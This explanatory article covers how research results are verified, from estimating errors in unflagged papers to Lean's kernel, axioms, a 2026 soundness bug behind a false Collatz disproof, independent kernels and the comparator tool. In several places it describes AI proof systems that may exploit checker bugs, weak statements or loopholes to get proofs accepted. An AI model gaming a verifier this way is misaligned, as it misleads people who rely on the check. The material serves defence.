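# Verifying research with machine-checked proofs and reproducible computation

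## What the absence of a reported error shows, and what verification adds

Verifying a research result means testing it with a procedure that a wrong result would probably fail. In mathematics, people and AI systems rewrite proofs in a formal language so that a program called a proof assistant can check every step. In the empirical and computational sciences, researchers rerun the original code on the original data, analyse the same data in other ways, or collect new data. Most published research has gone through none of this. A journal sends a paper to a few expert reviewers and publishes it if they are satisfied. The paper then remains unchanged in the literature unless somebody finds and reports a mistake.

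A result is *flagged* if someone has publicly reported an error in it, for example through a retraction (the withdrawal of a published paper), a correction or a counterexample. It is *unflagged* if nobody has, whether or not anyone has looked for errors. A claim is *verified* if it has passed a named check, and the word means little unless both the check and the exact claim are specified. A result can be both flagged and verified, since a theorem whose published proof contains a flagged error may still be true, and somebody may later verify it by another route.

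Unflagged papers far outnumber flagged ones. The database of Retraction Watch, a news site that tracks withdrawn papers, listed more than 60,000 retractions in July 2025 (*Weekend reads*, 2025), in a literature that grows by millions of papers a year. Many papers go unflagged because they are fine, but others do because nobody checked them, or because somebody did and told only a few colleagues.

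Mathematics has many errors that specialists know about but nobody has reported. Castillo-Ramirez (2026), in *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?*, describes a field in which papers stay uncorrected while the corrections circulate as folklore. For example, Castillo-Ramirez's own 2023 paper in *Semigroup Forum* contains a mistake in the proof of one theorem, though the theorem still seems to hold. A co-author noticed the mistake, and a few months later an AI model found it independently. During those months, the paper was unflagged even though its own authors knew the proof was wrong. Errors can also go unnoticed for a long time. *The Existential Risk of Math Errors*, an essay that collects such cases, recounts how Isaac Newton gave two arguments for the same answer to a probability problem. One of them was entirely wrong, and it misled readers for more than 250 years.

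### A positive-unlabeled problem

Machine learning researchers call learning from data like this *positive-unlabeled learning*. The goal is to train a classifier to separate two classes when only examples of one class are labeled and the unlabeled examples are a mixture of both. Bekker and Davis (2018), in *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data*, give medical records as an example. Records list diagnosed diseases and usually omit the ones a patient does not have, so a patient with no diabetes diagnosis may be healthy or may never have seen a doctor.

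In research, the labeled or "positive" examples are the papers known to be wrong. A paper without a label may be correct, or it may contain an error that the labeling process missed. Bekker and Davis consider it most naive to assume that every unlabeled example belongs to the other class, and note that people often do so anyway. Anyone who trains a model to recognise bad papers by comparing retracted papers with all the rest, and treats the rest as correct, is making that assumption.

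A little arithmetic shows how much it matters. Let *a* be the share of papers that are wrong, and let *d* be the chance that someone has flagged a given wrong paper. Assume for now that nobody flags a correct paper. Then a fraction *ad* of all papers is flagged, 1 − *ad* is unflagged, and *a*(1 − *d*) is both wrong and unflagged, so

$$P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{unflagged}) = \frac{a(1-d)}{1-ad}.$$

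If 200 of 1,000 papers are wrong and readers have flagged 20 of those 200, then 980 papers remain unflagged, and 180 of them, or 18.4%, are wrong. Learning that a randomly chosen paper is unflagged therefore lowers its chance of being wrong only from 20% to 18.4%.

With *a* fixed at 0.2, the result moves with *d* as follows:

| *d* | Flagged papers | Unflagged papers | Wrong among the unflagged | Share wrong |
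|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 200 | 20.0% |
| 0.1 | 20 | 980 | 180 | 18.4% |
| 0.25 | 50 | 950 | 150 | 15.8% |
| 0.5 | 100 | 900 | 100 | 11.1% |
| 0.9 | 180 | 820 | 20 | 2.4% |
| 0.99 | 198 | 802 | 2 | 0.2% |

Most of the benefit comes at high detection rates. If readers catch half of all wrong papers, one unflagged paper in nine is still wrong. To get that share below 5%, readers would have to catch about 79% of wrong papers (*d* ≈ 0.79), and to get it below 1%, about 96%.

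There is little evidence on the value of *d*. One of the few figures comes from *The entities enabling scientific fraud at scale* (Richardson, Hong and colleagues, 2025) and concerns paper mills, businesses that sell fabricated papers. According to Retraction Watch's *Fighting coordinated publication fraud*, Richardson and colleagues calculated from data through 2020 that journals had retracted 28.7% of suspected paper-mill products, and they expected that only around 25% would ever be retracted. With *d* at 0.287 and *a* still at 0.2, the formula implies that 15.1% of unflagged papers are wrong. *d* is presumably lower for honest mistakes in papers that nobody suspects, because the 28.7% figure covers only fraud, which investigators actively look for, and only papers that somebody already suspected.

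The value of *a* is no easier to estimate, partly because it depends on what counts as wrong. Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *To Err Is Human*, ran an error checker built on the language model GPT-5 over 2,500 papers from three leading AI venues, looking only for objective mistakes such as incorrect formulas and miscalculations. It reported at least one mistake in 99.2% of them. Counting every such paper as wrong would make the standard too broad to be useful. The checker reported mistakes that might change a result or its interpretation in 24% to 36% of papers, depending on the venue. It sometimes reports false mistakes and misses real ones. Human experts confirmed 263 of the 316 reported mistakes they reviewed, and in a separate test the checker found only 60% of the errors that the researchers had planted. The 20% used in the worked example is therefore a round number, but a plausible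 one.

In mathematics, the choice of standard matters even more. *The Existential Risk of Math Errors* reports a remark by Ralph Boas, an editor of *Mathematical Reviews*, that most new results were true but their proofs were perhaps wrong half the time. If that is roughly right, *a* is large for the claim "this proof works" and small for the claim "this theorem is true". But the essay also concedes that the evidence on how often published proofs are wrong is almost entirely anecdotal.

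The number of flags does not determine what share of the unflagged papers are wrong either. Twenty flags per thousand papers show only that *ad*, the share of papers that are wrong times the share of those that readers catch, is 0.02. If 20 papers are wrong and readers caught them all, no unflagged paper is wrong. If 500 are wrong and readers caught one in 25, 49% of the unflagged papers are wrong. Bekker and Davis point out that, without further assumptions, nobody can tell from such data whether the labeled class is rare or the labeling is sparse.

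### Why flags do not fall at random

The usual further assumption is that labels fall at random within the labeled class. Elkan and Noto (2008), in *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*, formalized it under the name "selected completely at random". Applied to research, it means that every wrong paper has the same chance *d* of a flag, whatever its field, age, readership or type of error. Write *x* for those features. Elkan and Noto proved that under this assumption

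$$P(\text{wrong} \mid x) = \frac{P(\text{flagged} \mid x)}{d}.$$

Only wrong papers are flagged, and a wrong paper is flagged with probability *d* whatever its features *x*, so P(flagged | *x*) is P(wrong | *x*) times *d*. Dividing by *d* gives the result. One can therefore train an ordinary classifier to tell flagged papers from unflagged ones and divide its output by *d* to get the probability of error. Even if *d* is unknown, the classifier's output ranks papers correctly from most to least suspect. The same reasoning gives a probability of error for each unflagged paper, and the formula in the previous section is the special case in which all papers have the same features.

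Elkan and Noto also showed how to estimate the constant, by averaging the classifier's output over labeled examples held back from training. In a synthetic test in which 20% of the positive examples had labels, the estimate was 0.1928. This method assumes that wrong and correct papers do not overlap in their features, which Bekker and Davis list as the strongest of the assumptions that make the share of positives identifiable. This assumption is unlikely to hold here, because a subtly wrong paper looks much like a correct one.

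The random-labeling assumption is even harder to defend. Bekker, Robberechts and Davis (2018), in *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption*, argue that most positive-unlabeled data has selection bias because the labeled cases were easier to obtain or more obvious. Research errors fit this description well, because readers can't find a coding mistake in a dataset they can't open, and access varies widely between fields. Miske, Abatayo and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioral sciences*, looked for the data behind 600 papers and obtained it for 54% of those in political science and 3% of those in education.

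*NASEM敦促学术期刊更快纠正错误* (文, 2026), a news article in China Science Daily, puts the usual delay between publication and retraction at about 2.4 years, so a paper published last year is likely to be unflagged whatever its quality.

Suppose the thousand papers consist of 500 that many people read and 500 that few people read, with 100 wrong papers in each half. Readers flag 18 of the wrong papers in the popular half and 2 in the other, so the overall *d* is still 0.1. Dividing each half's flag rate by 0.1 gives an estimated error rate of 36% for the popular papers and 4% for the obscure ones, when the true rate is 20% in both. The ranking is also useless, because it reflects only readership.

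If one knew, for each paper, the chance that somebody would have reported an error had there been one, one could in principle correct for uneven reporting by reweighting the reported errors. *Learning from biased positive-unlabeled data via threshold calibration* describes existing methods as either needing estimates of those chances or relying on overly restrictive assumptions. Such estimates would be hard to get for research papers. Journals usually do not even disclose when they first learned of a problem, though *Corrections and Retractions*, a November 2026 report by the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, recommends that they do.

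That report also urges journals to look for errors instead of waiting for complaints, which AI reviewers make much cheaper. More searching raises *d*, but more for some kinds of error than others. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through frontier models and two commercial review tools. The best system caught 71 errors, the worst caught 30, and all of them together caught 93. The seven that every system missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. A literature screened this way could therefore be nearly free of wrong numbers and still be missing many caveats. Litvak did not measure false alarms, which would also add up when the systems' results are combined. The formula assumes that every flag is right, so a person has to confirm what an AI reviewer reports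 before it can count as a flag.

Castillo-Ramirez used AI to check a few dozen mathematics papers. It reported mistakes in five of them, all of which Castillo-Ramirez found to be real. Such reports are often quick to confirm, because a concrete counterexample takes minutes to verify, while certifying every proof in a paper could take weeks. But Castillo-Ramirez does not know what the AI missed in the other papers, and warns that finding no mistakes in a paper is far from certifying it in Lean, a widely used proof assistant.

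### Checks whose success is evidence

Verification adds a check that a right claim has a fair chance of passing and a wrong claim has very little chance of passing. If a right claim passes with probability *p* and a wrong one with probability *q*, a pass multiplies the odds that the claim is wrong by *q*/*p*. The absence of a reported error is equivalent to passing a very weak check, in which every right paper passes and a wrong one passes with probability 1 − *d*, where *d* is the probability that a wrong paper is flagged. If *d* is 0.1, being unflagged multiplies the odds of error by 0.9. If half of right claims and one in a hundred wrong claims pass a more demanding check, a pass multiplies those odds by 0.02.

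Although this check fails half of all correct claims, a pass is still strong evidence that a claim is correct. A failure is much weaker evidence, since it only about doubles the odds of error. A claim that has not passed may have incomplete data, or a proof too long for anyone to have formalized yet, so it would be a mistake to group it with claims flagged for errors.

All of this depends on what "wrong" means, and different checks test for different things. Four of them need to be kept apart.

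A proof assistant can certify that a proof is valid, meaning that the conclusion follows from the stated definitions and assumptions. It certifies only the formal statement, which may not match the sentence in the paper.

Computational reproduction can certify that the reported numbers follow from the data and code. Someone applies the same analysis to the same data and checks whether the results match. This catches transcription errors and lost or altered files. It does not catch a badly chosen model or code that mixes up two variables, because the rerun repeats the same mistake.

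A check can show that *the conclusion survives other analyses* of the same data. In a robustness reanalysis, other researchers make their own defensible choices, such as which observations to exclude or what to control for. This can reveal that the conclusion holds only under the original authors' choices, but a flaw in the data can go undetected in every reanalysis.

Finally, replication can show that the claim holds in new data. It can also expose a finding that arose by chance or from a peculiarity of the original sample. It is usually the most expensive check on empirical work, and a failed replication can leave unclear whether the original was wrong or the circumstances differed.

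SCORE, a research programme on the credibility of the social and behavioural sciences, ran all three empirical checks on papers published from 2009 to 2018. *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioural sciences* gives final figures of 53.6% of the assessed papers reproducing precisely and 73.5% at least approximately. For *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), at least five analysts independently reanalysed one claim from each of 100 studies. Only 34% of the reanalyses gave the same result to within 0.05 standard deviations, but 74% reached the same conclusion. In *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), 151 of 274 claims (55.1%) replicated with statistical significance.

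The checks mostly do not pick out the same good papers, even though those percentages are close. The Center for Open Science reports in its summary of the programme that the three measures were only modestly correlated. A paper whose tables reproduce exactly can still fail on new data, and a finding can replicate despite small errors in the original tables.

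## How a proof assistant checks a proof

A proof assistant checks every step of a proof, whereas a computer algebra system performs calculations that are "correct most of the time" (van Doorn, *The internals of Lean*, 2024). Lean is the most popular proof assistant among mathematicians. Leonardo de Moura introduced it in 2013 while at Microsoft (Hales, *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, 2026).

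### From a statement to a checked term

Every expression in Lean has a type. The expression `3` has the type of natural numbers, and a function that doubles a number has the type of functions from natural numbers to natural numbers. A statement is also a type, and a proof of it is an expression (a *term*) of that type, so proving the statement means constructing such a term. An example is the theorem that if *p* and *q* are both true, then *q* and *p* are both true.

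```lean
theorem and_flip (p q : Prop) : p ∧ q → q ∧ p :=
  fun h => And.intro h.right h.left
```

The statement is `p ∧ q → q ∧ p`, where `∧` means "and" and the arrow means "implies". Read as a type, it contains the functions that turn any proof of `p ∧ q` into a proof of `q ∧ p`. The second line is one of those functions. It takes a proof `h`, pulls out its two halves and puts them together in the opposite order. Checking it takes four steps:

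1. `h` is a proof of `p ∧ q`, because that is the function's input.
2. `h.right` is therefore a proof of `q`, and `h.left` is a proof of `p`.
3. `And.intro` combines a proof of any statement *a* and a proof of any statement *b* into a proof of `a ∧ b`. Here it gives a proof of `q ∧ p`.
4. The whole function therefore turns proofs of `p ∧ q` into proofs of `q ∧ p`, which is the type that the theorem requires.

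If the author had left the halves in their original order, step 3 would have given a proof of `p ∧ q`, and Lean would have rejected the theorem because the types did not match.

Some checks also involve calculation. The theorem `2 + 2 = 4` has a one-word proof, `rfl`, which is a proof that anything equals itself. To accept it, Lean has to compute `2 + 2` and find the same number on both sides.

Few people write long terms by hand. They mostly write *tactics*, which are commands that build the term piece by piece:

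```lean
theorem and_flip (p q : Prop) : p ∧ q → q ∧ p := by
  intro h
  constructor
  · exact h.right
  · exact h.left
```

Here `intro h` begins the function, `constructor` splits the goal into its two halves, and each `exact` supplies a proof of one half. The result is the same term as before. Other tactics search for a proof automatically. An example on Lean's home page uses a single tactic, `grind`, to prove Euler's four-square identity, an equation in eight variables.

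Lean's *elaborator* runs tactics, interprets notation and fills in whatever the author left out. It passes the finished statement and term to the *kernel*, a much smaller part whose type check determines whether Lean accepts the proof.

### Why anyone may write the proof

Because the kernel checks the finished term, it does not matter how the term was produced. A faulty tactic may construct a wrong term, or an AI model may invent half of its argument, but the kernel should reject the result. Lecture notes from MIT compare a proof term to a cryptographic certificate, which can be hard to produce but is easy for anyone to check. A formal proof can therefore be credible even if nobody has read it. According to Hales, AI wrote the 13 million lines of Anthropic's formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, and no referee could read them line by line.

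The design follows the *de Bruijn criterion*, named after Nicolaas de Bruijn, the mathematician who started the early proof assistant Automath in the 1960s. A proof assistant meets the criterion if it produces complete proof objects that a small, separate program can check. Most interactive proof systems do so, according to the textbook *Theorem Proving in Lean*. The checker should be small because people have to trust it, and an expert can read a short program closely or write another version. Mathlib, Lean's main library, has 2.5 million lines, and many of its contributors have written tactics. If an error in any tactic could make an invalid proof pass, readers would have to trust every tactic.

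### Axioms and `sorry`

An *axiom* in Lean is a term that somebody postulates instead of constructing. As the manual's chapter on Lean's *Axioms* warns, a false axiom undermines every proof that uses it. Lean provides three:

- `propext` makes two statements equal if each implies the other.
- `Quot.sound` applies when one groups objects by some relation, as when 1/2 and 2/4 become the same fraction. It makes related objects equal after the grouping.
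- `Classical.choice` yields an element of any type that has at least one. Together with the other two, it gives the rule that every statement is either true or false.

Ordinary mathematics uses all three freely, so a typical research theorem depends on them.

In Lean, `sorry` is a placeholder for a missing proof. It lets an author continue with the rest of the work, but Lean shows a warning. Internally, `sorry` is an axiom named `sorryAx` that supplies a proof of any statement.

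The command `#print axioms`, followed by a theorem's name, lists every axiom that the theorem uses, including those it uses through other theorems. For `and_flip` the list is empty. Lean's official manual explains the possible entries in the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof*:

| Entry in the list | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `propext`, `Quot.sound`, `Classical.choice` | The standard axioms, which are harmless |
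| `sorryAx` | Part of the proof is missing, here or in a theorem it depends on |
| A name containing `_native` | The proof relies on the output of compiled code |
| Anything else | Somebody added an assumption |

The list of axioms reveals gaps that the editor does not show. Lean's editor puts a blue double check mark beside a theorem once the kernel has accepted it, even if the theorem depends on an earlier one whose proof is `sorry`. Adding an axiom can be legitimate. Someone could declare P ≠ NP as an axiom and prove what follows from it, but the check would then verify only that the result holds if P ≠ NP.

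The `_native` entries exist because the kernel is slow at heavy calculation. Lean lets an author run compiled code instead and assume the answer as an axiom, so the proof depends on the compiled code matching its definition exactly. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Trail of Bits, 2026) reports a text-slicing function whose compiled code did not match its definition, and uses it to produce a tiny "proof" of the theorem with blue check marks beside it. The kernel had no bug in this case, and the axiom list shows that the proof relies on compiled code.

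A participant on the Lean community's forum pointed out that `#print axioms` is ordinary interface code and may have bugs (Zulip Chat Archive, 2025). Tools that check untrusted proofs should therefore determine which axioms a proof uses without relying on that command.

### What a reader still has to trust

Lean's home page advertises a kernel that "guarantees absolute correctness". That is too strong, because even a proof with a clean axiom list depends on several other things:

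- The logic has to be free of contradictions, since a contradiction would make every statement provable. Hales cites a 1997 paper by B. Werner that translates set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics, into a type theory like Lean's. It also translates a version of that type theory back into set theory, with extra axioms about very large infinite sets. Lean's logic is therefore about as safe as a slightly strengthened set theory.
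- The axioms have to be acceptable, including any that the author added.
- The kernel has to implement the logic correctly.
- The definitions have to be right. If somebody defines "prime" in such a way that no number is prime, every claim about all primes becomes easy to prove. The kernel cannot detect this, or any other mismatch with the paper.
- The compiler that built the kernel has to work, and so do the software libraries the kernel uses. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) reports that Lean now refuses older versions of GMP, a library for arithmetic on large numbers, because their bugs could produce unsound results in rare cases.
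- The hardware has to work. A memory fault could in principle turn a rejection into an acceptance, but a second run on another machine would almost certainly reveal it.

A Lean file can run arbitrary code while Lean builds it, so a proof from a stranger could interfere with the check. For such proofs, the Lean manual recommends comparator, a tool that builds the file in an isolated environment and checks the exported proof outside it. Comparator also confirms that the proved statement is identical to one the user wrote beforehand.

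### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

In July 2026 the kernel itself turned out to have a serious bug. The Collatz conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if it is repeatedly halved when even, or tripled and increased by one when odd. On July 25, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted disproof that contained no `sorry` and that Lean accepted.

The disproof relied on a *soundness bug*, a flaw that lets a proof assistant accept a proof of a false statement. De Moura recounts in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026) that on July 28 Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of `False`, a statement from which every other statement follows, and reported the problem as issue 14576. Lean's developers had a fix an hour later and released a corrected version, 4.32.2, the same day.

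The kernel did not type-check one part of certain complicated data type definitions. Ordinary Lean source code could not trigger the bug, because the elaborator catches the faulty definition first. Kumar's disproof used *metaprogramming*, code that constructs definitions automatically, to send the definition directly to the kernel. De Moura classes the flaw as a programming mistake, not a hole in Lean's logic.

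According to *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug?*, Kumar used the disproof as a playful stunt in the launch of a company that works with a rival proof checker, not to pass it off as real mathematics, and anyone who reviewed the code could find the cheat.

Some people proposed restricting metaprogramming. De Moura rejected the idea because an attacker could bypass the elaborator in other ways, for example by writing Lean's compiled files directly. The kernel therefore has to reject bad definitions without relying on the elaborator.

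### Independent checkers

An independent checker is a second kernel that rechecks the exported proof terms. If the two kernels share no bugs, an invalid proof can pass both only by triggering a different bug in each.

The Collatz disproof passed both Lean's official kernel and an old version of nanoda, the main external checker for Lean, which Chris Bailey wrote in the programming language Rust. It exploited an unrelated bug in each. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) confirms that nanoda did not have the kernel's bug. Jeremy Chen had already reported the nanoda bug, and its fix was a week old when Gopinathan reported the Lean bug, so an up-to-date nanoda would have rejected the proof. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the AI model had seen Chen's report.

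A third kernel, lean4lean, had the same bug as the official one. Carneiro (2023) had announced it in *Lean4Lean* as a direct port of the official code, and the port left out the same check. Comparator didn't help either, because it used only the official kernel, as an earlier version of the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* noted.

The developers then concentrated on rechecking the kernel. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI searched it with an AI system specialised in cybersecurity and found further mistakes, all of which nanoda caught. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) lists twelve changes from this period, five of which fix soundness problems, including the Collatz bug. In September, version 4.34.0 fixed three more bugs that allowed a proof of `False`, which Selsam had found with OpenAI's internal models. Nanoda also accepted the proof that exploited one of them.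 Another was in the software that manages the kernel's memory and did not affect checkers built on other software.

De Moura's postmortem does not mention a recheck of existing libraries. The danger to them was small, since ordinary source code could not trigger the bug. A recheck has also become much easier. Since version 4.35.0, according to de Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, the command `lake check --paranoid` runs a proof through the official kernel and four others:

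| Kernel | Language | Origin | Collatz disproof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official | C++ | Lean's developers | Accepted until the fix |
| nanoda | Rust | Independent | Accepted by an outdated version |
| lean4lean | Lean | Port of the official kernel | Same bug as the official kernel |
| con-leche | Lean | Written by Claude, with a proof of consistency | Released later |
| con-ron | Rust | AI translation of con-leche | Released later |

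Con-leche comes with a proof that whatever it accepts has a model in set theory, so it cannot accept a proof of `False` unless set theory is contradictory. This rules out programming mistakes like the one in July. The assurance is partly circular, because the official kernel checked the consistency proof, and con-leche still depends on Lean's compiler. Con-ron addresses the compiler problem. It comes with a proof that it follows con-leche's checking algorithm, but it uses a different compiler, which is unlikely to have the same bug. Con-leche checks the whole of Mathlib in about 100 seconds on eight threads, and de Moura reports no problem with the library.

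### Do such bugs undermine trust?

Xena, a blog for mathematicians who are learning Lean, takes a more subtle view than the sceptics, who think passing Lean's check means little. Its post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) summarises their reasons, which are that Lean had a soundness bug and could well have more, and that AI models exploit flaws in whatever scores them.

Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, criticizes Lean's kernel for having built-in rules for complicated data types. The Collatz bug was in that code. Other proof assistants, such as HOL Light, start from a few basic principles and construct such types outside the kernel, where a mistake cannot cause a contradiction. Paulson also doubts the value of independent checkers because he knows of none that has caught a soundness error a kernel missed.

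The criticism of the kernel's size is strong, and Lean's developers are themselves working on simpler kernels. The criticism of independent checkers became outdated two days after Paulson's post, when de Moura reported that nanoda caught all the further mistakes Selsam had found. But nanoda accepted a false proof in September, which shows that two checkers can still fail together.

Nobody is likely to hit one of these bugs by accident, because the known exploits all needed deliberately constructed input. An honest mistake in a proof therefore still has a close to zero chance of passing the kernel. This is a better defence than the usual one, that such bugs are rare, public and quickly repaired. Gopinathan did report the bug in the open, and users had a corrected version within a day. But eight soundness fixes in two successive releases make "rare" harder to defend, although they came from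 an unusually intensive search. After a repair, anyone who has the files for an old proof can easily recheck them with the corrected kernel.

The defence is weaker for a proof from an AI system that was rewarded in training for getting proofs accepted, since such a system may look for bugs. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug?* records a $256 bet between two specialists. One expects that within a year an AI-generated proof of a significant result will pass comparator and survive at least 48 hours of expert attention before anyone finds the flaw. The other also expects more bugs and more cheating, but thinks experts will notice quickly. Exploits tend to be fragile and need unusual commands. For example, Lean immediately reports an error if someone writes out the faulty definition from the Collatz disproof as ordinary source code.

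The specialist who trusts experts to notice exploits still worries about those hidden in very large proofs, which are also the hardest to recheck. De Moura warns that the current method of running external kernels will not scale to the billion-line libraries that people in the Lean community are now proposing.

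## How to judge a claim that a proof was checked in Lean

When a paper comes with a note that Lean has checked the proof, the kernel has settled only part of what a reader needs to know. In November 2026 the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, writing on Xena, set out four questions that somebody has to answer before such a note supports a claim of correctness:

1. Does the Lean statement match the theorem in the paper?
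2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove the theorem as stated?
4. Does the code exploit a bug in Lean's official kernel?

The questions apply to any Lean code, but Buzzard is particularly concerned with AI-generated code. It makes sense to ask them in this order, because a correct proof of the wrong statement is no use. Anyone who also wants to rely on the paper's printed argument has to ask a fifth question, whether the formal proof follows that argument.

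Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* applies Buzzard's questions to the 26 Lean files behind the theorems on that website, which an AI model writes:

| Question | Result for the 26 files |
|---|---|
| Matching statement | 13 descriptions on the site claimed more than the files prove, and 20 further discrepancies await correction |
| Compiles | 24 files did under the current version of Lean |
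| Proves the theorem as stated | No `sorry` and no added axioms, but 8 theorems depended on `Classical.choice` although the site claimed otherwise |
| Survives other kernels | All 26 did, after repairs to the files that no longer compiled |

AI agents did the reading, and one website is a small sample. The kernels reported no errors, and most of the problems were mismatches between formal statements and English sentences. This is what one would expect, since kernels don't check whether the two match.

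### Reading the statement

Buzzard gives an example of a wrong statement that compiles without an error. Rearranged slightly, it reads:

```lean
import Mathlib

def FermatsLastTheorem : Prop :=
  ∀ n : ℕ, 3 ≤ n → ∀ a b c : ℕ, a^n + b^n ≠ c^n
```

This looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, which is that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is at least 3. But `ℕ`, Lean's type of natural numbers, includes 0. With *a* = *b* = *c* = 0 and *n* = 3, the statement requires that 0 + 0 ≠ 0, which is false. The code compiles anyway because `def` only gives the statement a name, and a false statement is still a statement. What could not compile is a proof of it. A proof of the opposite is short:

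```lean
theorem not_flt : ¬ FermatsLastTheorem :=
  fun h => h 3 (by norm_num) 0 0 0 (by norm_num)
```

This takes a supposed proof `h` of the statement and applies it to the exponent 3 and the numbers 0, 0 and 0. The tactic `norm_num`, which does arithmetic, proves that 3 ≤ 3 and then that 0³ + 0³ = 0³, which contradicts what `h` provides. The correct formal statement has three more assumptions, `0 < a`, `0 < b` and `0 < c`. Anthropic's formalization includes them, according to Asher (2026), in *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?*

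Mistakes like Buzzard's, which make a statement false, are fairly harmless because nobody can prove the statement, and somebody will eventually check it when the proof attempts fail. Mistakes that leave the statement true but weaker than intended, or different from it, are dangerous because a proof of the wrong statement will pass every later check.

That happened in a project to formalize results about prime numbers, which Tao (2026) describes in *A small cautionary tale with autoformalization*. The project asked for a proof of an inequality, and AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's theorem-proving system, quickly supplied one. Another participant then pointed out that the formal inequality was not the intended one. In several places it used natural-number division, which rounds down, instead of ordinary division. This made 3/2 equal to 1, so the term *n*^(3/2) had become *n*^1. An AI coding assistant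 had written the formal statement, which looked fine because it type-checked, and Tao took the blame for not reviewing it carefully enough.

Lean's conventions for normally undefined expressions cause similar trouble. Every function in Lean has to return a value, so Mathlib assigns defaults, such as 0 for division by zero. The function `sInf` returns the least element of a set of natural numbers, or 0 if the set is empty. A definition that begins "let *n* be the least number such that…" therefore compiles even when no such number exists, and theorems about *n* are then theorems about 0.

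A statement can also be empty because its assumptions contradict each other, which makes it easy to prove. In a Zulip Chat Archive discussion of standards for AI-generated proofs, Jason Rute mentions inconsistent variables placed before a theorem as one simple way to make a proof look believable when it isn't. Such variables are easy to miss because Lean lets an author declare variables and assumptions far above the theorem that uses them.

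Besides reading the statement and its definitions, a reader can test them. To check that the assumptions don't contradict each other, the reader can construct an example that satisfies all of them and have Lean check it. To test a definition, the reader can prove that it holds for a few familiar objects and fails for a few others. If a file defines "prime", for example, the reader should be able to prove that 7 is prime and 9 is not. The reader can also try the smallest inputs, such as 0, 1 and the empty set, by hand. None of these tests proves that a statement is faithful, but a wrong statement will often fail one of them, and they take much less work than reading the proof.

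The amount of code to read varies enormously. For Fermat's Last Theorem it is a few lines, because Mathlib contains every definition involved and people have reviewed Mathlib. Buzzard contrasts this with a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, an open problem in geometry, submitted to a Google DeepMind collection of formalized conjectures. The statement alone, without a proof, relies on more than 10,000 lines of code on top of Mathlib. The same difficulty affects proved theorems, such as the classification of finite simple groups, whose statements depend on large unreviewed libraries.

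### Compiling the code

Few people can compile the largest Lean proofs. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem, Buzzard ran the code in a sandbox, in case it did something harmful, and soon ran out of memory. Buzzard declined to make any claim about the proof until Anthropic provided temporary access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, where the code compiled. Most readers of a proof that large will have to rely on someone else's report that it compiled, and they should find out who made that report.

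A useful claim of verification also includes the Lean version and the exact revision of the code. Lean changes often, so without these details, a failure to compile may show only that the code is old. The two files on Artificial Wasteland that had stopped compiling failed because of changes in Lean. Only one of the site's 25 sets of instructions for rechecking its proofs specified a Lean version.

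### Comparing the proof with a separate statement

Once a reader has decided what the formal statement should be, they still need to check that the submitted code proves exactly that statement. Reading the theorem in the submitted file is not enough, because Lean is extensible and a file can change what its notation means. The Lean Language Reference treats any unreviewed AI-generated proof as potentially malicious for this purpose and recommends always checking it with comparator, the tool introduced in the previous section.

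The reader gives comparator two files. The *challenge* file contains the theorem as the reader understands it, with `sorry` in place of a proof:

```lean
import Mathlib

theorem flt : ∀ n : ℕ, 3 ≤ n → ∀ a b c : ℕ,
    0 < a → 0 < b → 0 < c → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n := by
  sorry
```

The *solution* file comes from whoever claims to have the proof, and has to contain a theorem with the same name, the same statement and a real proof. According to the tool's documentation, *Comparator*, the check runs as follows:

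1. It builds the challenge in a sandbox and exports the result.
2. It does the same with the solution.
3. It confirms that every definition used in the challenge's statement is identical in the solution. If the solution had redefined `ℕ` or `<`, it would fail here.
4. It confirms that the proof uses only the axioms that the reader has permitted, normally the standard three.
5. It replays the solution through Lean's kernel and, if the reader has switched on the option, through nanoda as well.

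A pass therefore answers Buzzard's second and third questions and much of the fourth, but only if the reader can trust the challenge file and everything it imports, and has not already compiled the solution. Hostile code in the solution could have altered the challenge during the build. Someone who follows Buzzard's list in order, compiling the code before comparing statements, should therefore compile it on a separate machine or in a sandbox like Buzzard's.

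Comparator has another weak spot when the challenge leaves something for the solver to define. Suppose a competition asks whether the Riemann hypothesis is true. The challenge might leave a blank called `ChallengeSolution` and ask for a proof that the Riemann hypothesis holds if and only if `ChallengeSolution` does. The intended answer is "True" or "False", but a solver can fill the blank with the Riemann hypothesis itself. The solver then only has to prove that the hypothesis is equivalent to itself, and the submission passes every automatic check. The documentation warns that an additional verifier, possibly a person, must always check how such blanks were filled.

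Rute would not forbid additional axioms, since one could stand for an important earlier theorem that is too hard to formalize, but thinks each one makes a proof twice as hard to trust. To see which axioms a theorem uses, a reader has to check that theorem specifically. Artificial Wasteland found that the list printed by `lake check` covers everything in the project, including Lean's own basic library. It listed all three of Lean's standard axioms for a test project whose only theorem used none.

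The most important limitation is that somebody has to write the challenge. If the AI system that produced the proof also wrote the challenge, a pass shows only that its two files agree. Somebody still has to read the challenge, but it is one short file, and a mathematician who reads it can ignore the proof, however long the proof is.

### OpenAI's 722 papers

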